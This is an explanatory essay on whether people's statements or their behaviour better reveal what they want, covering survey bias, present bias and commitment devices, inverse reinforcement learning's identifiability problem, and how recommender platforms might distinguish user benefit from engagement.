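Answers to specific questions predict behavior better than answers to general ones. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) asked married women about contraception and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. The women's attitude to birth control in general correlated with their use of the pill at 0.08, while their attitude to using the pill in the next two years correlated at 0.57. A tutor who wants to know what a student will do tonight will therefore learn more by asking about tonight than by asking whether she cares about her education.

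Statements also match later choices better when people know the options. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more overstatement for specialty goods, which take more effort to assess. Some surveys include "cheap talk", a short script that warns people that respondents tend to exaggerate and asks them not to. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, cite studies in which this warning lowered answers most among people who didn't know the product well, which suggests that they exaggerate most without it.

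But the warning, known as cheap talk, isn't reliable. Xhakollari and colleagues examined twelve articles that tested it, and only three reported a clear reduction in the bias. More encouragingly, Penn and Hu found that cheap talk closed an average of 41% of the gap between hypothetical and real spending, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*.

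Telling people their answers mattered closed 95% of the gap between what they said and what they chose. So people may answer more honestly or carefully when their answers have consequences, even if no money changes hands. Asking people how certain they were closed 99% of the gap, but this figure needs some caution. Researchers typically count an unsure "yes" as a "no", and they have to choose the cut-off for "unsure". A suitable cut-off can make the average right even when many individual answers are wrong.

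People's answers are less reliable when they have an audience. Lades, Zawojska and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalies or Expected Behaviors?*, note that people answer surveys partly to look good to others and partly to look good to themselves. Christopher Leggett and colleagues (2003) measured the effect of an audience among visitors to Fort Sumter, a historic site in South Carolina. Visitors who spoke to an interviewer said they would pay 23% to 29% more than visitors who filled in a form and dropped it in a box. The student might likewise answer more candidly on a form than to her tutor, though she would still be open to wanting to impress herself.

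### Whether behaviour is the right test

Nearly all of these studies use people's behaviour as the standard for judging their statements. Hawkins complains that researchers who study choice treat revealed preferences as a gold standard and turn to statements only as a last resort. What counts as behaviour also varies. Some of the definitions collected in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) compare hypothetical answers with payments in an experiment, and others with choices in real markets. Hu is cautious about the "real" spending in his data because it took place in a classroom arranged as a shop.

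Economists who estimate the value of public goods test stated values in two main ways. They can check whether a stated value matches what people pay when the payment is real, which they call criterion validity. They can also check whether it is consistent with a theory of rational choice, which is one part of construct validity. Under that theory, for instance, a person should value a small item about the same whether she is buying or selling it. Survey answers often fail this test, and critics have taken the failure as proof that surveys don't measure preferences.

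People's real choices can be inconsistent too. Jack Knetsch and John Sinden (1984) let some participants pay $2 to keep a lottery ticket, and exactly half did. They offered other participants $2 to give up a ticket they already had. If about half of people valued the ticket at more than $2, about half should have refused to sell, but 76% refused. The format of a request can also change real payments. When Patricia Champ and Richard Bishop (2006) asked people for actual donations towards wind power, they raised an average of $86 by asking for a yes or no to a set amount, and $36 by letting people pick an amount from a card.

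Lades and colleagues argue that many supposed defects of surveys are ordinary features of how people decide. They cite a study in which the amount people said they would pay for clean air varied with that day's air quality, and others in which the weather affected what people bought. A survey that reproduces these quirks can forecast behaviour well and still fail the test set by the theory. Neither forecasting well nor passing that test shows what a person values. If someone would ask more to sell a ticket than she would pay to buy it, her survey answers can match her real trades perfectly without showing which price reflects what the ticket is worth to her.

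How far behaviour can correct a statement depends on what the statement claims. The student's "I'll study tonight" includes a prediction, and by midnight her log will show whether it was true. "I would pay $50 to protect that marsh" is also a prediction, so hypothetical bias is a real error. But somebody who says $50 and gives $20 may have forgotten how much money she had in the bank, rather than misjudged how much she values the marsh.

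"Finishing my degree matters more to me than the videos" predicts much less about her later choices. The statement would be doubtful, as Watson says, if she never felt any inclination to study, but it can still be true on an evening when she is tired or tempted and doesn't study. So a researcher who counts every lapse as a false report has assumed part of what he set out to find out.

A better test removes an obstacle without giving people any new reason to want the thing. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) did this at a company that offered its employees free flu vaccinations. Some employees received a letter that prompted them to write down the day and time when they would go. This raised the vaccination rate from 33% to about 37%. Nothing in the prompt made the vaccine more attractive, so at least some of the additional people vaccinated were probably already willing and would not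 have gone without the prompt.

Prompting people to plan doesn't always work. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked gym members to plan the days and times of their visits and found no effect on how often they went. Those members may have wanted to exercise less than they claimed, or something other than forgetting may have kept them away. The student could similarly write down a time for her coursework. If she then studied most evenings, her tutor would have good reason to believe what she had told him. If she still watched for two hours, he would know only that the lack of a plan wasn't the main obstacle, and he would have to look for others before concluding that she didn't want the degree.

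## When people choose what they do not endorse

Writing down a time for her coursework won't help the student much if she weighs her options differently when the evening comes. Present bias can make a person drop a plan even though she has learned nothing new and still thinks the plan is worth as much as before.

### A plan that fails on the night

Suppose an evening's study costs the student 6 units of effort that night and brings her 10 units of benefit later. She gives full weight to anything immediate and multiplies everything else by 0.5. On Sunday, when she plans her Wednesday evening, the effort and the benefit both lie ahead, so she halves both:

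0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2.

Skipping the work is worth 0, so she plans to study. By Wednesday night the effort is immediate, and she halves only the benefit:

0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1.

So she doesn't study. On Thursday she wishes she had, because the effort would be over and the benefit, still to come, would be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her. She then makes the same plan for next week.

She could protect the plan with a commitment device, such as an immediate penalty for skipping. Any penalty above 1 would make her study. But she will look for such a device only if she expects to need it. Economists call her naive if she expects to weigh things on Wednesday as she does on Sunday, and sophisticated if she knows she won't.

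Someone who only partly foresees her own impatience can end up worse off than if she had made no commitment at all. Suppose the student expects to multiply later benefits by 0.55 on the night. She predicts that studying will then be worth 0.55 × 10 − 6 = −0.5, so she sets a penalty of 0.75 for skipping it, which would be enough to make her study if her prediction were right. But she actually multiplies later benefits by 0.5, which makes studying worth −1, so she skips it and incurs the penalty as well.

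### Films for tonight and films for later

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) looked for this kind of reversal by asking people to choose among 24 films. Some were lowbrow, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and others highbrow, such as *Schindler's List*. *Applications of Present Bias* (Bushong, 2022) reports that 66% of people picked a lowbrow film when choosing for that night, 37% when choosing for a week ahead, and 29% when choosing for two weeks ahead.

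The experiment treats lowbrow films as "vices", which bring small rewards now and large harm later. A reader whose email Farrell (2004) posted in *More on Netflix* doubted that this fits films, since an evening with *The Mask* leaves a person little worse off than an evening with *Schindler's List*. The results could also arise without bias because, as Bushong notes, people may be unsure what they will want in two weeks. The student could reverse her plan for a similar reason. If she expects studying to take 6 units of effort, and a headache on Wednesday raises that to 12, she will skip it even if she gives later benefits their full weight, because the benefit is only 10.

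Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, tested the idea on 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers listed films they wanted, held up to three at a time and paid no late fees. The list recorded what they planned to watch, and the order of returns suggested what they watched first. Volunteers rated 500 of the films on how far each was a film people should watch and how far it was one they wanted to watch.

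The same customer tended to keep "should" films longer than "want" films. When a customer rented a "should" film and then a "want" film, she was more likely to return them in the opposite order, although the increase was only 1.3%, from a baseline of 12%. The difference in how long customers kept the two kinds shrank as they gained experience. Milkman and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn about their present bias, because customers with a good reason to put off highbrow films would have kept doing so. But some may have learned to order only the highbrow films they meant to watch, bringing their plans into line with their choices.

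### Gym members who stay at home

People who join a gym spend money on a plan to exercise. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), studied the records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract at more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, though a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Eighty percent would have spent less by paying per visit, and the average loss over a membership was about $600.

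Someone aware of their own weak self-control might overpay for a gym membership on purpose, because under a flat fee each extra visit is free, which removes one excuse for staying at home. But members expected to make 9.5 visits a month and made 4.17, so many of them had misjudged themselves. For those who quit, an average of more than two full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract. Members on monthly contracts were also 17% more likely than those on annual contracts to stay beyond a year, although they paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time.

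DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that people are overconfident about their future self-control, or about how efficiently they will get things done. They admit that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could explain most of the findings, but not the mistaken forecasts.

Anyone who infers values from choices has two choices to interpret here, since the same person bought the gym membership and stayed at home. The purchase is some evidence that she wanted to exercise, but poor evidence of how much. An economist who saw only the contracts and assumed that members had predicted their visits correctly would have concluded that members went at least twice a week.

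### Savings accounts that customers cannot open

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer an account from which customers could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so a customer who trusted her later choices had little reason to want it. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 opened one.

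Before the offer, interviewers had asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. A person who takes the 200 pesos now but would wait for the 300 in the second choice resembles the student, who is patient on Sunday and impatient on Wednesday. Women whose answers showed this pattern were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, though the estimate is imprecise. Among men the difference was small and could easily have been chance.

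The survey answers were noisy too. About 27.5% of clients were more patient about the distant choice than the immediate one, as present bias predicts, but 19.8% showed the opposite pattern. Ashraf and colleagues think the opposite pattern is mostly noise, and the first presumably contains some noise too.

After a year, clients who had received the offer had saved 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, a gain equal to 81% of their earlier savings. But half the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Another group had received the same visit and encouragement to save, but no offer of the account. Their average savings didn't differ significantly from those of the clients who had the offer, although more of the clients with the offer increased their savings.

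Self-control may not have been the only motive, since a woman might also lock up her money to keep it from her husband or her parents. Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open an account, which counts against the idea that women were hiding money from their husbands. But single women in the Philippines often live with their extended families, so they may have wanted to keep money from relatives.

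By the end of the year, 110 of the accounts with a chosen date had matured. Clients were then free to withdraw their savings, but they left the money in 109 of these accounts. This is the best sign that they approved of their commitment, though some with only 100 pesos in the account may not have bothered to collect it.

### Commitments to do more and to do less

If people take up commitments because they want to exercise or save more, they should refuse a commitment to do less. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this in an experiment with 1,248 gym members. Members could take a sum of money with no conditions, or receive the same sum only if they visited the gym often over the following weeks. They could also choose to make the payment depend on going less often.

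About half of the gym members who accepted a contract committing them to go more often also accepted one committing them to go less often. It is hard to think of an aim that would explain both choices. They may have misunderstood the offer, liked the sound of a challenge, or wanted to go along with the researchers. The contracts did increase exercise, but members' decisions to accept them had little to do with how inconsistent their choices were over time. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made members more aware of such inconsistency, although people who realise they have a self-control problem should want more help with it.

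So a tutor can't conclude much just from learning that the student has installed an app blocker. He could give it more weight if she had paid for the restriction, but people seldom do. Bushong describes an experiment in which 102 people decided in advance how much tedious transcription to do on later dates. When they could make those decisions harder to revise for free, 59% did so, but almost nobody would pay for it. Those who chose the free restriction tended to have more present bias.

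Refusing to commit in advance is also weak evidence of what a person values. Someone who naively expects to study on Wednesday sees no need to commit, however much she wants the degree.

People who want to restrict themselves can choose restrictions that are too weak. *When Commitment Fails* describes a later savings account in the Philippines that required regular instalments and let clients set their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose a great deal, but more than half the clients defaulted. Like the student with her penalty of 0.75, they seem to have underestimated how large a penalty they needed. In another study that Bushong reviews, people in India at risk of high blood pressure paid in advance for visits to a doctor and would get part of the money back if they went. Between 62% and 77% of those who signed up never went.

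### Limits on phone use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, recruited in 2020, that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could set daily limits for each app that took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet over twelve weeks their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, compared with participants who didn't have the feature.

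Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants to use the apps less for twenty days. They used them 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted, and 19 minutes less a day over the following three weeks. Since the effect outlasted the payments, part of people's use seems to be habit. Using the apps one day makes them more tempting the next, and people don't fully take this into account when they decide how long to spend on them.

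The researchers estimated from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues put the share at about a third. If the 31% average applied to the student, self-control problems would explain about 37 minutes of her two hours. She would still watch for nearly an hour and a half without them, so a tutor who blamed her whole evening on weakness of will would probably be overcorrecting. She may be further from the average than most people, and the experiment didn't include TikTok, the app many people now have in mind when they worry about endless scrolling.

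The estimate also depends on the assumption that what people want when they set limits on their use counts more than what they want when they later reach those limits. This is because it measures how far their use exceeds what they would choose without temptation.

### Whether the planner should overrule the person who pays

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin defended this assumption in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). They judge a person's welfare from a long-run point of view, as if she were weighing her whole life before any of it became immediate. For the student, this means dropping the 0.5. An evening's study is then worth 10 − 6 = 4, which she loses by skipping it.

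One argument for this view is that the student accepts it nearly all the time. She wants to study when she makes her plan on Sunday, and on Thursday she wishes she had. She disagrees only on Wednesday night, when the videos are in front of her. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would also want to act on his long-run view.

A student may favour studying on Wednesday when she thinks about it on Sunday, decide against it when Wednesday comes, and wish on Thursday that she had done it. It is easier to approve of studying on Sunday and Thursday because she would only have to do the work on Wednesday. Counting the days on which she approves therefore biases the result towards the days when she doesn't have to make the effort. Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo argue in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism* (2015) that a reversal doesn't show which preference is the mistake, much as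 Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden did about Joe's cake.

Thomas Schelling (1984) discussed a harder case, in which a pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during labour even if she begs for it, and then does beg for it. Her earlier request was calm and considered. But most of us would hesitate to say that only the earlier request expressed what she really wanted, since during labour she knows something about the pain that she could only guess at before.

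Regret doesn't settle the matter either, because people's regrets change with time. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan asked students and alumni about their winter breaks. Soon after the break, students were more inclined to regret working too little. Students looking back a year and alumni looking back forty years were more inclined to regret enjoying themselves too little. The student who regrets on Thursday that she didn't study might regret at sixty that she didn't go out, so her regrets could support either choice.

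Commenters on Farrell's post were divided in much the same way. One had often rejected subtitled classics at the end of a long day and still regretted it. Another thought people who cancelled their subscriptions over unwatched films might just have let themselves feel guilty about not watching what was good for them.

So a plan deserves more authority if the person knew what carrying it out would be like, and not merely because she made it early and calmly. A new gym member who expects to make nine or ten visits a month doesn't know this yet, but a saver does if he has gone without the money for a year and then leaves it in the account. The student has now had many Wednesday evenings, and if she still plans to study, it is hard to dismiss her plan by saying she doesn't know what it involves.

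It would also help to ask her at ten o'clock what she thinks of what she is doing. The calculation gives −1 on Wednesday night whether she thinks "I need a rest, and I'm right to take one" or "I really should stop this". If she thinks she needs the rest, she has changed her mind, at least for the evening, and the critics are right that the tutor needs a reason to prefer her view on Sunday. But if she thinks she should stop, she doesn't endorse what she is doing even while she does it, so the planner has no rival judgement to overrule.

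### Apps that people use and wish did not exist

A person with perfect self-control can also choose something she would rather be without, if her choice depends on what other people do. Suppose everyone in the student's year makes plans on Instagram. Being on it with everyone else is worth 3 to her, and being the only one off it is worth 0, because she would miss the plans. If nobody had it, they would meet some other way, which would be worth 5 to her. She will use Instagram every day, and she is right to. Her use shows that she prefers being on it to being the only one off it, but not whether she prefers it to nobody having it, because she can't remove the app from everyone else's phone.

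Tom Slee argues in *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart* (2006) that what people get from a choice often depends on what others choose. Each person can therefore choose sensibly, and all of them can still end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached together.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) first asked college students how much money they would want for deactivating their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while other people kept theirs. The 2023 version of the paper reports averages of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The usual method treats such sums as the value of a product to its users, and by that measure both apps make students considerably better off.

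Then they asked about deactivating the accounts of other students at the university as well as the participant's own. The average user was now willing to pay $28 for this to happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the app existed. The published version reaches the same general result. The standard measure shows a benefit, but it becomes a loss once the researchers count the effects on people who don't use the app.

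The participants had a real incentive to answer carefully, which makes the result more convincing than a survey in which people just complain about social media. But the result covers only college students and a four-week break. Few of them probably knew what a month without TikTok on campus would be like, and they may have overestimated how much they would enjoy it. Some may also have wanted everyone to stop partly because that would help them stop too, so the result may partly reflect the self-control problem that Allcott and colleagues measured.

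Still, a student can say she wishes nobody had the app and open it ten minutes later without contradicting herself. The tutor who points to her phone log would be making the mistake Hawkins describes with houses, because he would be inferring whether she would want nobody to have the app, an option nobody has offered her.

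## Why behaviour alone cannot identify a person's aims

The tutor's log covers a few months of evenings and only the options the student had. Suppose he instead had a perfect record of what she would do on any evening, real or hypothetical, in any mood and with any apps on her phone. He could then predict everything she did. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that he still couldn't work out what she wanted from the record alone.

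Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in inverse reinforcement learning, an artificial intelligence technique meant to let a machine learn people's goals by watching them. Because people pursue their goals imperfectly, the machine has to infer both a hidden goal and a hidden "planner", as the two researchers call it. The goal gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner turns a goal into behaviour and includes all of a person's skill, haste, bias and forgetfulness. A planner and a goal fit a person if that planner, given that goal, would produce exactly what she does.

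Any goal can pass this test. Suppose somebody claims that the student's only goal is to become an astronaut. The claim fits her behaviour if he pairs that goal with a planner that ignores goals and always outputs what she actually did each evening. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. Nobody would believe in such a planner, but it is hard to say what rules it out.

### Three pairings that fit her evenings

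Suppose the student always studies at noon and always watches videos at ten. Each row of this table fits that behaviour perfectly.

| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Nothing. Every action scores 0. | She acts by reflex and would do the same whatever she wanted. |
| Exactly what she does. Studying at noon and videos at ten score 1, and everything else scores 0. | She always picks the action with the highest score. |
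| Anything but what she does. Studying at noon and videos at ten score −1, and everything else scores 0. | She always picks the action with the lowest score. |

None of these is the ordinary explanation, that she wants the degree and has trouble in the evenings. More data wouldn't rule them out, because the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Knowing all her beliefs wouldn't rule them out either, though it would have been enough to explain Romeo's choice. The rows differ in how her wants and beliefs lead to her actions.

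### Why the simplest pairing need not be the right one

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pairing by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

If a planner and a goal together fit a person's behaviour, a program that describes them can be turned into one that produces the behaviour by adding a line that runs the planner on the goal. So no pairing that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Each pairing in the table is nearly that short, because it consists of that program plus a few lines such as "score 1 for whatever she does". These absurd pairings are therefore among the simplest that fit.

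The ordinary explanation is that the student values her degree but gives too much weight to whatever is immediate. An opposite explanation predicts the same behaviour. It reverses every score, so that graduating is bad for her, and also reverses the planner, so that it aims at the opposite of whatever goal it receives. The two changes cancel out and add only a couple of minus signs to the program, so an observer who relied on simplicity couldn't tell whether she wanted to graduate or to fail.

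Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the ordinary explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. An accurate explanation would have to give the size of each of a person's biases. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and they judge their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions. A compact theory of human error would undermine this part of the argument, but the mirror image would remain, and it is enough on its own to show that simplicity can't pick out the right goal.

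The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pairing had the shortest program, but she would have to know the true pairing first.

All these pairings give the same forecasts, so the problem matters only to someone who wants to act on the student's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much it could matter. If a helper knows nothing about the planner, then whatever he does, he will do at least half as badly as possible on some goal that fits everything he has seen.

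### What people assume about one another

People often agree in their everyday judgements of each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone. A tutor, for example, assumes that students rarely enrol in order to fail. Watching other students cannot establish this, though he may feel that he learned it that way, because their behaviour also fits the opposite aims pursued irrationally.

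In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. The first goal requires her to win the hand and the second requires her to lose it, yet both lead her to call.

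Someone who could inspect the procedure in Alice's head might learn which it was, for instance by finding a step that estimates her chances from the cards. They would have to be sure that the step really did that, which is hard to establish in a brain. Watching her play when she knew what Bob was holding would also help, but only if the observer already assumed that she pursues what she wants fairly sensibly.

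The same difficulty arises if we suspect that the app is to blame for the student's evenings. If adverts manipulate people into buying a product, their purchases could be those of rational people who like the product, or of people whose aims haven't changed but whose behaviour the adverts have overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann can describe both possibilities in their framework, but an observer needs an outside assumption to choose between them.

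### How much an assumption helps

An observer who assumes something about how a person plans can learn a good deal about what she values from her behaviour. Suppose a student skips an evening's work that would take 6 units of effort. If her tutor assumes that she gives later benefits their full weight, he will conclude that the work was worth less than 6 to her. If he assumes that she halves later benefits, he will conclude only that it was worth less than 12. Her plan on Sunday to do the work then implies that it was worth more than 6, so its value lies between 6 and 12.

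Some uncertainty about a goal is harmless. For example, doubling all the student's scores would not change her ranking of the options. Other uncertainty comes from seeing a person in too few situations, and an observer who knows how she chooses can reduce it by watching her in more situations. But longer observation alone can't make up for a wrong assumption about how she chooses.

Researchers usually assume that people choose the best option, or that they choose better options more often and make only random errors. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard assumptions are well known to be wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much remains uncertain about a person's goal under each of the most common assumptions, and how far her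 behaviour can depart from each one before the assumption leads to faulty conclusions.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred goal. Some mild errors may do little damage, but an observer who doesn't know how his assumption is wrong can't easily tell whether the error is harmless or serious.

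### Two students who watch fourteen videos

A platform that selects what to show people has to infer their aims from a very imperfect record of their behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who refills the bowl whenever a guest finishes the potato chips. To set aside profit motives, they imagine a platform designed only to benefit its users but able to observe only how long they stay.

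Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having a reflective part and an impulsive part. While the reflective part is interested, each item is worth *v* to the user. For each item, she also gives up *W*, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere. After each item, the reflective part stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her, but she still gives up *W* for each one. She may be unable to stop at that point, because after each item the impulsive part makes her continue to the next with probability *p*, which they call the "moreishness" of the content.

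A session therefore has two stretches. While she is interested, she watches 1/(1−*q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Afterwards she watches another *p*/(1−*p*) items on average and loses *W* on each. If she visits at all,

expected length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*).

She stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. Suppose Mia and Zoe use the same app, with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1 for both.

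| | *q* | *p* | Videos while interested | Videos afterwards | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 10 × 0.5 − 4 × 1 = 1 |
| Zoe | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 × 0.5 = 7 |

An engineer who judged the app by average session length would think it served them equally well, but Zoe gets seven times as much from it.

He might try comparing how much their sessions vary. If he trusted the model, this would distinguish Mia from Zoe, because the standard deviation of session length is about 10.5 videos for Mia and about 13.5 for Zoe. But it wouldn't work in general, because swapping *p* and *q* leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. If each video is worth 3, a user with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8 gains 16 per session, while one with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9 gains only 1, and no statistic of their session lengths would distinguish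 them.

### What happens when the platform maximises viewing time

Suppose the engineer tries increasingly moreish videos on Mia and keeps every change that makes her stay longer. Her *q* stays at 0.9, so her net benefit is 5 − *p*/(1−*p*).

| *p* | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0, because she stays away |

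Every change looks like an improvement until her sessions reach 15 videos. By then she gains nothing from the app, and if *p* rises any further, she quits. The engineer sees his most engaged user leave without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some people delete their accounts after using them heavily.

More moreish content isn't always worse for Mia, because the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be better. Suppose each video's value is 1.5 + *p*, so that it rises with moreishness. Mia's net benefit then climbs from 5 to about 9.7 when *p* is 0.68, before falling to zero when *p* is about 0.93. An engineer who maximised session length would help her up to the peak and harm her beyond it, but session lengths would keep rising throughout.

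Session length can mislead an engineer even when users never act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Suppose *p* is 0, so the user is fully in control of herself. She might watch ten videos worth 1.5 each, for a net gain of 5 after subtracting 1 per video, or twenty worth 1.2 each, for a net gain of 4. An engineer who goes by session length would choose the twenty, although she gains less from them.

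The model leaves out habits and assumes that people correctly estimate whether a visit will be worth it, both of which matter for the student. A user who overrated her self-control, as the gym members did, might keep opening the app long after it had stopped being worth it.

It also makes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective part's preferences as the person's actual ones. If the impulsive part's enjoyment also counted, Mia's last four videos might be the best of her evening.

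### What people say after a session

The simplest way to tell Mia from Zoe is to ask each of them how many videos she wanted to watch. If they answer accurately, Mia will say ten and Zoe fourteen. Mia's four unwanted videos equal *p*/(1−*p*), so the engineer can work out that her *p* is 0.8.

Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to decide when to trust the behavioural data. If people report less satisfaction after changes that lengthen their sessions, the platform should rely less on session length. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop viewing. They also warn against simply minimising unwanted viewing, because a person who never opens the app does no unwanted viewing.

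This method assumes that a user remembers what she wanted and reports it accurately afterwards. The student might say "ten" because it sounds like a reasonable number to have wanted.

### Whether people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose looking at when people return instead of how long they stay. The researchers, who work at Meta, think that a person who gets something worthwhile from a visit will keep coming back, whereas the pull of a merely moreish visit soon wears off. In their model, the rate at which someone returns at a given moment is

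μ + the sum, over all past visits, of α₁β₁e^(−β₁*s*) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂*s*).

Here μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and *s* is the time since the past visit. On average, that visit's moreishness sets off α₁ further visits, and its usefulness sets off α₂. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂ respectively, and the model requires β₁ to be larger than β₂.

Suppose the impulsive pull halves every six hours and the useful pull halves every ten days. Three days after a visit, less than a thousandth of the impulsive pull remains, compared with about four fifths of the useful pull. A user who returns after three days is therefore probably not returning because of the last visit's impulsive pull. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an analyst can estimate both effects from the times of people's visits.

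Agarwal and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. The method also assumes that a person values whatever keeps bringing her back, and by that standard smokers would value cigarettes highly. Agarwal and colleagues say that they leave long-term addiction out of the model, but a person can also return to an app out of ordinary habit, or because her friends make plans on it, even if she wishes nobody had it.

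### Comparing ratings with choices

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. In their model, each item has some enrichment, meaning what the user really wants from it, and some temptation, meaning its immediate pull. Both affect her choices and her ratings. The key assumption is that enrichment carries more weight in her ratings than in her choices, because people usually think harder when they rate something.

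Suppose enrichment makes up a quarter of the student's choice score and three quarters of her rating score, and temptation makes up the rest.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Comedy clip | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |

A person chooses a clip but rates a documentary higher. An analyst who knows both scores and the weights can work out how enriching and how tempting each item is.

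But suppose he reversed the weights, and thought that enrichment made up three quarters of her choice score and a quarter of her rating score. He would then calculate from the same scores that the clip has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2, and he couldn't detect the mistake from the scores. Someone who thinks people rate films to look cultured, and watch what they truly enjoy, might even prefer the reversed weights.

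Anwar and colleagues also consider what people would do if they left the platform. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight. A good film does little for someone who never starts it, so the best recommendation for a user who would otherwise gamble online may be a science programme entertaining enough to compete with gambling. For a user who would otherwise revise for an exam, it may be something dull enough that she goes back to revising.

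To recommend the right thing, the platform has to know how enriching the alternatives are. It can see that a user has left but not what she does next, so Anwar and colleagues suggest asking people in short surveys. They also assume that the attractiveness of outside activities follows a known statistical pattern and is unrelated to how enriching those activities are. That seems doubtful for a student whose main alternative is coursework.

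In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, Anwar and colleagues' method gave users more enrichment than recommending items by ratings or clicks. It also did better in a simulation based on real film ratings from the MovieLens website. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people turned down, so the researchers had to simulate those choices, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The results suggest that the method works if its assumptions are true, but they don't test whether real people's ratings depend more on enrichment than their choices do.

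### Breaks that people choose to add

Some platforms let users add reminders to take a break. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a break interrupts the user's impulsive part and gives the reflective part a chance to leave. Four of Mia's fourteen videos come after she has lost interest, and a break just before any of them would let her stop. Zoe would carry on after every break. If many users leave straight after a break, the platform has good reason to think that its content is moreish. If more and more users add breaks while the platform is working to lengthen their sessions, it may be gaining that time against their interests.

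This assumes that a user's decision to add a break expresses her aims better than her later decision to ignore it. Some gym members signed contracts both to go more and to go less, which is a reason to be careful about treating such decisions as evidence of what people want. Watching what people do at a break is probably more informative than counting how many add one, since leaving takes some effort and adding a reminder takes almost none.

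A platform could also let each user decide which evidence it should use. Anwar and colleagues suggest offering people a choice at the start between their system and one that maximises engagement, and expect the reflective self to choose theirs. This assumes that the reflective self is the one choosing. The student might well ask for a feed that helps her stop if asked at noon, but at ten she might ask for the one that maximises engagement. The designers would therefore largely determine her answer by deciding when to ask her.

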